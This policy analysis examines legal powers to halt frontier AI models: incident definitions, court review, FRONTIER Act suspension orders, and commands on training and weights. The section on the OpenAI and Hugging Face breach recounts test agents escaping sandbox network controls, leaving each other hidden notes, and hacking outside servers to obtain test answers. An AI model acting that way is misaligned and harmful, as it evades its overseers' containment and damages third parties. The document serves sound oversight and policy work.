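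Only the second kind requires harm, so if Heron disabled its own monitoring, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The fourth kind, however, has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could include a customer-service system that started giving unauthorised discounts. Keeping orders reasonable would then depend largely on the requirement that the response be proportionate.

The list fits misuse by people less well. If a user found a reliable way to make Heron help with a biological weapon, the misuse would not count as the second kind of incident until it had caused deaths or damage. The government could try to describe it as a loss of control, since the developer never intended that goal, but discovering that misuse is possible is not yet an incident. A mine inspector, by contrast, can act before the roof falls. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson,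 president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the draft, however, credible risk is the test for the graduated tools that companies might have to maintain, while an order requires that an incident has already happened.

The order may also come late, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary can act sooner on information from another source, but often only the company will know about the incident.

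All four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test, since the test is meant to find such behaviour, but it is much harder to defend for a model that escapes. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that a model which has broken into another company's systems is no longer in a test. The developer could reply that the draft leaves "other structured testing" undefined and doesn't require it to take place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the point by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays within the test environment.

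The sponsors say that their bill addresses both OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face and the problem with Anthropic's models in June, but as drafted it might not have authorised an order in either case. Broadband Breakfast notes that the OpenAI breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's case began with a report that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which is not clearly a covered incident. Roll Call also describes Anthropic's models as new, so the revenue test could have excluded them. The Secretary's annual updates would not obviously help with the incident definition, because the draft applies them only to the definitions of entities and technology. However, Roll Call includes incidents among the matters that the agency would decide, so the introduced bill may be more flexible.

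### Anthropic's draft and the role of a court

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's approach to stopping a model differs from the Kill Switch Act's in almost every respect. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only if it persuaded a federal court. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

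This is the stronger power in one way, because a court could act before the harm happened and could stop a model's release as well as its use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, a fifth of the time the Kill Switch Act gives companies to report an incident. But the model would stay available until the government had won its case.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why safety advocates thought the government would rarely win an order to stop access to a model under Anthropic's draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the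 harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

Others criticised the evidence that would reach the court, because evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

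TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use the power when they need it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and might need another look. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

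Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both can be true only if the draft exempts those powers from the bar.

Cimino compared the procedure with how courts deal with urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He added that even workplace law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

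A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm the model would then do while a court considers the case, and *C* the cost of a needless shutdown over the same period. Stopping first is better when:

> *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*H* + *C*)

If the shutdown would cost $50 million and the harm would be $1 billion, stopping first is better whenever *p* is above 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 5 percent. Mowshowitz argues that *H* could be vastly larger, which would push the threshold close to zero. Cimino's concern about abuse is mainly about *p*, because an official who wanted to punish a company could claim a high probability. The formula doesn't prevent that unless someone independent checks the evidence.

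An order could address both concerns by taking effect at once and lapsing after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. Under the Kill Switch Act, an order would take effect immediately, but the official who issued it would conduct the first review, and the draft sets no deadline for the court. Anthropic's draft provides for an independent judge but leaves the model running in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported a power to stop dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he also wanted mandatory testing. On 7 December he wrote that some congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's policy framework as legislative text, and that he had not read the resulting text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he acknowledged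 his team had been wrong to turn the ideas into what looked like a complete bill, and that the wording on overriding state law was too broad.

凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report with a translation of the post, lists what Amodei said Anthropic would now support, including mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and limits on the pace of development that could delay or block a release on safety grounds. He wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Neither of the mistakes he acknowledged concerned the court procedure, so Anthropic has not publicly withdrawn the requirement that the government win in court before a model goes offline.

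## The case for stopping training and internal use

Closing an endpoint has no effect on a model that has no outside users. Such a model can still do damage, because staff may give it tools, passwords and a network connection months before its release. A thief who copied the weights during that time would have a working model that no order to the developer could switch off.

An order is also easier to carry out before release, when every copy of Heron should still be on machines that its developer owns or rents. No pharmacy or hospital depends on the model yet, so a mistaken order harms fewer people. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply during this period, because it covers only systems that a company already offers to others.

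### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders during a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full ability. The research model was responsible for most of the breach.

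The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet, and could download software packages only through an internal server. On 8 July agents got past that server's controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, and found its users' passwords and access keys exposed online. They shared these on a message board improvised from the internal server's folder names. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

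The agents broke into OpenAI's own systems too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems in pre-release testing.

The dates in OpenAI's report show when an order could have helped.

| Date | What happened | What an order could have prevented |
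|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training runs, agents tried to get around network limits and began leaving each other notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. | Possibly the later breach, if the order covered training |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. | The breach, if the order suspended the test |
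| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server. It took the server offline, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. | The breach, if the tests had stayed suspended until an outsider had checked the fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Further intrusion, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to order |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face and began containment. | Only a repeat |

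The best opportunities to act came while only OpenAI had the facts. Even within OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

An order on customers' access would not have stopped the test. To be useful, an order would have had to cover training in May and internal use in late June. Training and use overlap because developers now train agents partly by giving them tasks and tools, then adjusting the weights according to the results. A model can therefore act on other computers before its training is finished. OpenAI reports that the research agents behind July's message board had trained while the earlier board was open. They may have learned the habit then, although the timing alone does not prove it.

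### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The clearest proposal for reaching this stage is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Rep. Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

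The Hugging Face breach involved the relevant kind of conduct, but OpenAI's account describes nothing close to that amount of harm. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do something much worse.

An order could cover all of a developer's work on a model, or only particular people, purposes or means of access. It could also apply only while a certain safeguard is missing. The Secretary could therefore have suspended OpenAI's cyber tests until the package server was secure, while letting staff use the models for other work. Each order must identify the developer and the model, describe what creates the risk, and set a timetable for compliance. It must also state the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

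The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk is too imminent for that. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant assessment methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them.

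A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a hearing can shorten it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses seven days after that decision. If the developer requests a hearing on the day it receives the order, the decision is due by day 30 and the order lapses by day 37. If it applies on day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, five days before the 45-day limit.

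The Secretary has to issue a final order in those last few days, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the developer can resume, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against similar activity unless the facts have materially changed. A careful official would prepare the final order during the hearing.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order early if its conditions are met or the danger has passed.

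Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. At the earlier hearing, which the Commerce Department would run, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. That standard favours the government much more than the one in Anthropic's draft.

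Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and every day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General can ask the court to enforce an order, and the court must do so if someone has broken it or is about to. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prison may deter executives at a very rich company more than fines would.

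An order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and joins in the forbidden activity. A cloud provider that received a copy and kept running Heron's training job could face the same penalties as the developer.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any gap in it would be serious because officials could not use another law on the same grounds.

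### What an order to stop training has to specify

The FRONTIER Act leaves the practical details of suspending "development" to each order. An order to Heron's developer might read:

> From 6 p.m. today, the developer must stop every process that changes Heron's weights, on any machine. It may save one last checkpoint. It must keep all checkpoints unaltered where they are now, and send us a list of them by noon tomorrow. It must not resume training from a checkpoint anywhere, or help anyone else do so. It must not use Heron, or anything Heron has produced, to train another model. Staff may run Heron only in tests that our inspector has approved.

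The order refers to changes in the weights because "the training run" would be too narrow a term. While the main run continues on one cluster, another team may be fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint elsewhere. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it can give a model new abilities with far less computing than the original run.

Letting the developer save a last checkpoint is a compromise. The developer could otherwise lose several hours of work on thousands of chips, a serious loss if the order proves mistaken, but saving the checkpoint means the order leads to one more copy of a possibly dangerous model. The extra risk is probably small if the developer already has a checkpoint from that morning.

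Freezing the checkpoints preserves evidence and allows work to resume later, but it does not stop anyone from moving the run, so the order deals with that separately. A training checkpoint is usually several times larger than the finished weights because it also contains the data the training program needs to continue, but a developer can still send it to another data centre. An order under the FRONTIER Act would help because it would also bind a subsidiary or a company that bought the checkpoint.

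The ban on training other models is needed because Heron's abilities can pass to a model that contains none of its weights. The developer could have Heron write millions of worked solutions, known as synthetic data, and train a second model to imitate them. Unless an order provides otherwise, the FRONTIER Act would extend it to models that a developer makes by modifying Heron's weights, and to any model "developed after service of the order" that the developer trained "in substantial part" on Heron's outputs, weights or internal workings.

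A developer could dispute both phrases. A second model might already be half trained when the order arrives, or Heron's text might make up only 15 percent of its data. The Secretary could avoid the argument by naming the second model in the order, but would first need to know it existed.

### A run halted at 60 percent

Suppose Heron's developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on 15,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. On day 69, when the run is 60 percent complete, the developer receives a provisional order to suspend it. The developer saves a checkpoint and does not ask for a hearing. The Secretary never issues a final order, so the provisional one lapses after 45 days.

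The developer then loads the checkpoint and completes the remaining 40 percent in 46 days. Heron is ready on day 161 instead of day 116, a delay of 45 days. If the developer can double the number of chips and the run speeds up in proportion, the remaining work takes 23 days and the delay falls to about 22.

The government can use that time to investigate, or the developer can use it to improve its security. If neither happens, the same danger returns, because the developer still has the training data, the code and everything its staff have learned. The 15,000 chips are also idle, so the developer could start training a different model the next day unless the order covered that too.

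The checkpoint already contains the results of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and staff can run it. It will probably be less capable than the finished Heron, but nobody can tell from the 60 percent figure how much less. Developers often make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of a run, which can improve a model quickly. If this phase needed 5 percent of the planned computing, the developer could turn the checkpoint into a more useful model in about six days. An order that only prohibited completing the original run might not prevent this.

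The example also shows a problem in the FRONTIER Act's definitions. The U.S. House text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heron will not pass that total until day 77, when the run is two-thirds complete, so on a strict reading there is no frontier model for an order to name on day 69. Heron's developer, however, already counts as a frontier developer, because the bill includes companies that have started training such a model.

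The government could answer that section 8 covers "development", which must include the work of producing a frontier model. That seems the better reading. But the bill covers only models that someone has made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, and a developer might argue that it has not yet used a half-trained model. Congress could remove both doubts by including any model that a developer is training with the intention of passing the threshold. The problem is smaller when a developer builds on its own existing model, because the bill also counts the computing used for that model.

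### Objections to acting this early

Outsiders have trouble seeing what happens inside a developer, as the July breach showed. Reporting requirements are part of the answer. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require similar reports to the federal government, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. It would also require the largest developers to give an independent verifier access to their records at any time. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

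These rules would help only if someone recognised the danger. A report by OpenAI's management in early July might have left out the messages between agents, because the relevant leaders did not know how important those messages were. A verifier reading the original logs would have had a better chance of recognising the danger. But the bill requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company could train a dangerous model without one. Confirming that a developer has obeyed an order is a separate problem, which inspectors might solve partly by checking chips and power use.

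Stopping a run by mistake would be expensive. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 15,000 chips in the example cost $720,000 a day, or about $32 million over 45 days. The developer might lose much more if a competitor released a similar model first. It would still keep its completed work, because of the checkpoint, and lose only time. For a $32 million mistake and a $1 billion harm, the earlier formula for deciding whether to stop first gives a threshold of about 3 percent. If the delay cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

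Stopping internal use could also prevent researchers from finding out what is wrong with the model. Mining law deals with a similar problem by letting people into a closed area to repair it. An AI order should likewise allow supervised tests, as the invented order does.

The third objection is that a half-trained model may not yet have shown the ability that would make it dangerous, and a weak result today doesn't show what another month of training will add. Developers still treat test results from partway through training as useful. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' own policies include tests during training and commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready. A government order would move the decision to halt to someone who doesn't profit from continuing.

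With the same information, that official might well have made the same decision as OpenAI's staff, who on 27 June had direct access to the systems, looked into the alert and still thought the test could continue. The official would also have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident therefore makes a stronger case for suspending a badly contained test than for halting a whole training run. Suspending a test causes little disruption, and officials need only show that the containment has failed, without predicting what the model will become. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that narrow, but still requires evidence of a catastrophic risk.

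### California's recommendations and the Sanders bill

California's proposals would go further in some respects. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommends letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures. They would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so the state could receive evidence before a model was complete.

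The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The cap would target this activity, whichever model was involved, and could apply before any emergency. Legislators would have to decide how much human input takes a project outside the cap. Otherwise a developer might avoid it by having an engineer approve each new design without reading it.

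None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block new state requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, independent auditing and incident reporting. It does not list shutdown orders among the blocked requirements, and section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to stop a model but lose the testing rules that would help it decide when to use that power.

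A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop much more development, without waiting for a finding about a particular model. Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing the OpenAI incident as a reason for it. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.

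Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. It could therefore cover Heron's 60 percent checkpoint if a few more days of training would bring it to that level, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition depends on how much computing the developer has already used. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business.

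The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command. Developers usually try to remove a capability by training the model further, so the pause would need an exception for that work. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed. For a model like Heron, that would have to include destroying every checkpoint the developer could rebuild it from.

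## The case for acting on model weights

An order that halts Heron's training or closes its endpoint leaves the weights on the developer's drives, ready to load again within minutes. Chips and customers are replaceable, but the weights hold the result of months of computing. Together with the model's architecture, the design that determines how a program uses them, they are "the entire, functioning model", in the words of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

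Acting on the weights makes most sense when the danger will outlast a short suspension. Suppose Heron can help design a pathogen and its developer has found no reliable way to train that ability out. If an official closes the endpoint for 45 days, the weights will be just as dangerous when the suspension ends. The weights are also the part of Heron that a thief would want, so they need protection even while nobody is running the model.

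### How quickly weights can move

Heron's trillion weights, at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file. A byte is eight bits, so over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second:

> 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits
>
> 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A real transfer would take somewhat longer, because drives and networks rarely reach their full speed. But links inside a data centre can be much faster. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined a computing cluster partly by connections of more than 100 gigabits a second. At 100 gigabits a second, the file would take 80 seconds to transfer.

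Physical goods give officials more time than model weights do. Emptying a warehouse of 1,000 pallets takes 39 lorry loads at up to 26 pallets each, and an inspector at the gate can count them. An aircraft can leave the country within hours, but it needs a crew and somewhere to land. Moving pallets or an aircraft also leaves nothing behind, whereas Heron's weights can be copied to a second place in 13 minutes and still remain in the first.

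An hour's notice of an order against moving weights would give someone time to send four complete copies over the 10-gigabit link. Most developers would not do that, but a single employee could. Such an order is therefore one of the better cases for using the FRONTIER Act's exception, which lets the Secretary of Commerce skip the usual notice.

A developer can also slow a thief by capping how fast data can leave its machines. At 10 megabits a second, the file would take more than nine days to transfer. Heron could still serve customers, because text takes up little data. If an average answer is 6 kilobytes, the weights are as large as about 167 million answers. The method is less useful for a very popular model, since a service that sends 100 million answers a day sends that much data in under two days.

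### Four commands that conflict

"Acting on the weights" can mean any of four commands.

| Command | What the developer must do | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Encrypt the files, let fewer people open them, and disconnect spare copies from networks | Authorised staff can still run Heron |
| Do not transfer them | Keep every copy where it is and send none to anyone else | The developer can still run Heron, and a thief can still try to take it |
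| Preserve them | Keep the files unaltered, along with records of how staff and customers used Heron | The dangerous file still exists |
| Delete them | Erase every copy, including checkpoints and backups | Copies that the developer has hidden or forgotten, and the means to train Heron again |

Anyone with permission can still use Heron under the first three, so an official would usually combine them with an order to stop inference.

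Deleting a model's weights conflicts with preserving them as evidence. If Heron broke into a hospital's network, investigators would want to run the same weights under the same conditions, then change one condition at a time to find out whether the fault lay in the training, the safeguards or a user's instructions. Logs record only what Heron did on that occasion. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights would help with this, and Rep. Lieu's office explains the bill's provision on forensic records as a way to learn from failures. But keeping the weights longer for investigators also leaves them exposed to theft for longer.

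The other commands can conflict too. If intruders are already inside the developer's network, the weights may be safest somewhere else, but moving them is a transfer, and so is giving investigators a copy. Encryption protects the file but destroys the evidence if someone loses the key. An official could avoid most of these problems by allowing one supervised copy onto a drive with no network connection and then requiring the developer to erase every other copy, which would leave one file to guard.

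If a deletion order proves mistaken, the developer must repeat Heron's 116-day training run, which would cost about $84 million at the earlier chip price. If the danger is real, deletion alone offers limited protection, because a developer that still has the data and code can rebuild Heron in the same time and at the same cost unless the order also prohibits training.

The earlier formula for deciding whether to stop first can be adapted to a model that the developer has already shut down and secured. Let *p* be the probability that Heron is dangerous, *q* the chance that someone steals it from storage, *H* the harm a thief could then do, and *C* the cost of training it again. Deletion is better than storage when:

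> *p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

With *p* at 50 percent, *q* at 2 percent and *H* at $1 billion, the left side is $10 million and the right side is $42 million, so the official should keep the file. If the harm could reach $100 billion, the left side rises to $1 billion and deletion is clearly better. The formula leaves out the value of the weights as evidence, which is another reason to keep them at first.

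### What the law lets an official command

The emergency power in the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act fits some of these commands better than others. The bill counts a developer's "storage" of a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict only the model's development, deployment or internal use. If Heron sat unused on a badly protected drive, the Secretary might see a catastrophic risk but have no clear power to address it. The Secretary could forbid any use of Heron until the developer improved its security, but a developer with no plans to use Heron would have little incentive to do so.

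A ban on transfers is easier to fit under the bill, because deployment includes letting a third party copy the model. To cover a contractor who is helping to develop Heron, an order would have to restrict development as well. Section 8 does not mention deletion, and a power to suspend or restrict an activity for 90 days at a time would be a weak basis for permanently destroying weights.

For a few months the United States also had a standing restriction on transfers of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added weights to the export control list, the list of items that may need a government licence to be sent abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

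Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. But he points out that this control would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It would affect the developer's foreign employees, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. Some of those employees might be the researchers the developer needs to fix the model.

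### Proving that a file is Heron

An order on weights has to identify them, and a cryptographic hash does this precisely. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a short letter or a terabyte of weights. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, an inspector can treat them as identical, since no one has shown a practical way to make two different files that share one.

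The test can confirm that a file is a copy of Heron, but it cannot rule that out. If the developer changes a single weight from 0.4137 to 0.4138, the file gets a different hash, although Heron will behave as before. Encrypting the file or saving it in another format also changes the hash. A developer could get round an order against "the file with this hash" by altering one number.

Hashes are most useful for checking that a developer has preserved its files. An inspector can record the hash of each file on the day of the order and calculate it again 45 days later. If the two match, nobody has altered the file. If the order requires deletion, an inspector can search the developer's drives for the same hash, which will find a forgotten backup but not a disguised copy.

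If the inspector has the original weights, comparing them number by number can reveal some altered copies. How well this works depends on how someone made the new version:

- Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly.
- Compression makes the file smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. At half a byte per weight, Heron would fit in half a terabyte and cross the 10-gigabit link in under seven minutes.
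- Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them.
- Distillation trains a second model on Heron's answers, so comparing the weights would reveal nothing. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way.

### Which versions are the same model

The weights alone are a poor guide to which of these versions an order should stop. Fine-tuning could remove Heron's refusals to help with weapons while barely changing any weight, which would make the new version more dangerous than the original. A distilled model may have the same dangerous ability but share no weights with the original. Officials care about that ability, but testing every version for it takes time.

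Ancestry is a more practical test in an emergency. The official can order the developer to list everything it has made from Heron, and can restrict all of it until tests show which versions are harmless. This depends on good records, like those that let the FAA extend its grounding of the MD-11 to two related aircraft. The restriction also covers harmless models, such as a small one the developer distilled from Heron to sort email.

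The vetoed SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both use ancestry, but they set different limits on it. The table shows how each kind of change affects a single weight of 0.4137.

| Version of Heron | What happens to the weight | A "covered model derivative" under SB 1047? | Within an order on Heron under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | It stays at 0.4137 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | It moves slightly, perhaps to 0.4139 | Unclear for cheap fine-tuning | Yes |
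| Compressed | It loses digits and becomes 0.41, or disappears | Probably | Yes |
| Merged | Averaging it with 0.1205 from another model gives 0.2671 | Probably | Yes |
| Distilled | The new model has no matching weight | No | Only if its development follows the order and relies substantially on Heron |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. Because the definition only required these activities to stop, a developer could have completed a full shutdown without deleting any files.

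The California Legislature listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, certain fine-tuned copies, and a copy combined with other software. All four are copies of the original model, so the list would not have covered a distilled model.

Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At the earlier chip price and speed, $10 million buys 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the clause applied only between those two amounts. Above that range, the result counted as a new covered model. The clause missed nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which fell below the range, including a $50,000 job to remove Heron's safeguards. Legislators probably did not intend this, and a court might have avoided it by treating the cheaply fine-tuned version as a copy combined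 with other software, since a model needs other software to run.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by setting no minimum for changes to the weights. Its non-exhaustive list of changes includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), quantization, pruning and merging. The Secretary could still exempt a model that sorts email.

### The FTC's orders to delete models

The US government has already required some companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done so in settlements with companies it accused of misusing personal data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reasoning that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they develop with it. An early example was the FTC's 2019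 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. According to Digiday, the order covered algorithms that originated even partly from the Facebook data at issue.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Whether the order covers a model depends on the data used to develop it, regardless of how much computing was used or how similar its weights are to another model's.

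Everalbum had to certify the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury, but the order did not require an independent expert to search the company's drives. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records within 10 days, interview staff who agreed, pose as a customer and use its ordinary powers to compel evidence. An investigator posing as a customer might have noticed that a face recognition product still worked, but could not have told which weights it was using.

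The order also dealt with the conflict between deleting a model and keeping it as evidence. Everalbum could keep a model if a government agency requested it or another legal duty required it, including the rules on evidence in pending litigation. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete the model and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement within 30 days after the duty ended. An emergency order could use the same sequence, with stricter security while the model is kept.

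Under its settlement over Kurbo, a weight-management app that children used, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) had to delete models it had developed even partly with children's personal information from the app. The terms quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) are the same as Everalbum's, with 90 days to comply and a sworn statement from the company. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC (2022).

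The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models that it or others had derived from them, again with a sworn statement. Within 60 days Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received this material, instruct them to delete it and demand written confirmation. It had to forward the instructions and any replies to the FTC, which could then see who had not answered. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The ban made a secret copy much less valuable to the company, so the FTC did not have to rely entirely on proof of deletion.

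These methods suit the FTC's purpose better than they would an emergency. If Everalbum had left a copy on an old drive and never used it, the company would have gained nothing, and the order would largely have succeeded. But a forgotten copy of Heron would be as dangerous as any other if a thief found it. The threat of a perjury charge discourages lying, but an executive who has overlooked a backup can honestly swear that every copy has been deleted.

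The companies had also agreed to these terms and had weeks or months to carry them out. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel say the FTC can often obtain by settlement remedies that a court might not grant. They add that many complex models took years and millions of dollars to develop and are hard to replace. A developer ordered to delete a model immediately would be much more likely to fight the order, so Congress would need to provide the power explicitly.

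The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion at all. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, that required no deletion. The same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deletion remedies were "viewed as the more extreme measures" but that all options remained available, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*.

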